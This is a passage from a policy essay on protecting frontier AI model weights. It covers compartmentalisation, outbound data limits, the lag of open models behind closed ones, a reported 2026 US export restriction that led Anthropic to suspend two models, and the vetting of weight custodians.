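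Services can help with both, because a researcher who calls a training service doesn't need to know how it divides the model among chips. Code review has the opposite effect, because a central team that reads every program written for the weights will soon know more of the company's ideas than almost anyone else. A company with formal compartments would need separate reviewers for each, which means smaller teams and longer queues. Internal AI assistants that can read the whole codebase create a similar problem, because they may reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another.

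### Rivals that catch up anyway

Another objection is that the lead may not last long enough to justify the expense. The best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to six months on public benchmarks, though the real gap is probably longer. If a company begins a twelve-month security programme to protect its newest model, others may match that model before the programme is finished.

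Any one model's lead is temporary, which is a reason to build controls that later models can use too, such as services, signing and trained reviewers. But a lead of months can matter a lot. If a model can find software flaws that no public model can find, its owner can help others fix them before attackers have the same ability, unless the attackers have stolen the model. The lag in public models is also weak evidence about an unreleased model that a company uses to speed up its own research.

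The objection is useful for deciding when to relax protection. If a model's remaining lead is four months instead of a year, a thief gains little from a theft that takes longer than four months, so the outbound limit can rise from 16 to about 48 kB per second. Once an open model matches the company's model on every test of dangerous abilities, the company could move its model to a less protected system and give researchers more freedom with it. It should first check what the model's weights reveal about its successor, because the two may share an architecture, training methods and weaknesses.

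### When a government restricts access by nationality

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw access to two models because of an export restriction, not a theft. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any destination or any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off access for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after negotiations, but it could impose a similar one on another model or company.

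Separating roles by kind of access would not have exempted those employees. The restriction applied to releasing the model to a foreign person, and Anthropic's response stopped even query access, so researchers who had never been able to copy a weight file also lost the model. Homeland Security Newswire adds that a model's answers can count as controlled technology, for example during a test of chemical or cyber capabilities. Fixed operations and query access both return results, so neither removes that risk.

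Separation could have made the interruption less damaging. If the company had moved most development to small, random and public models, foreign staff could have continued that work. With individual logins and reliable records of nationality, it could have blocked particular employees from two models without affecting their other access. It might also have offered the government a narrower arrangement, in which vetted foreign staff could use approved operations but only licensed staff could possess the weights, though we don't know whether the department would have accepted this.

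Having few custodians is a risk here. If a company has 12 people who can approve emergency access and seven are foreign nationals, a similar order would leave five to cover every night and weekend, and the company might have to stop a training run. It can prepare by keeping enough custodians whom such an order would not affect, and by rehearsing without the others.

Vetting may be a more lasting answer. A week before the restriction, a presidential memorandum directed US defence and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough protection against the most capable states, so a company aiming for SL5 may need the government's help with vetting its American custodians too.
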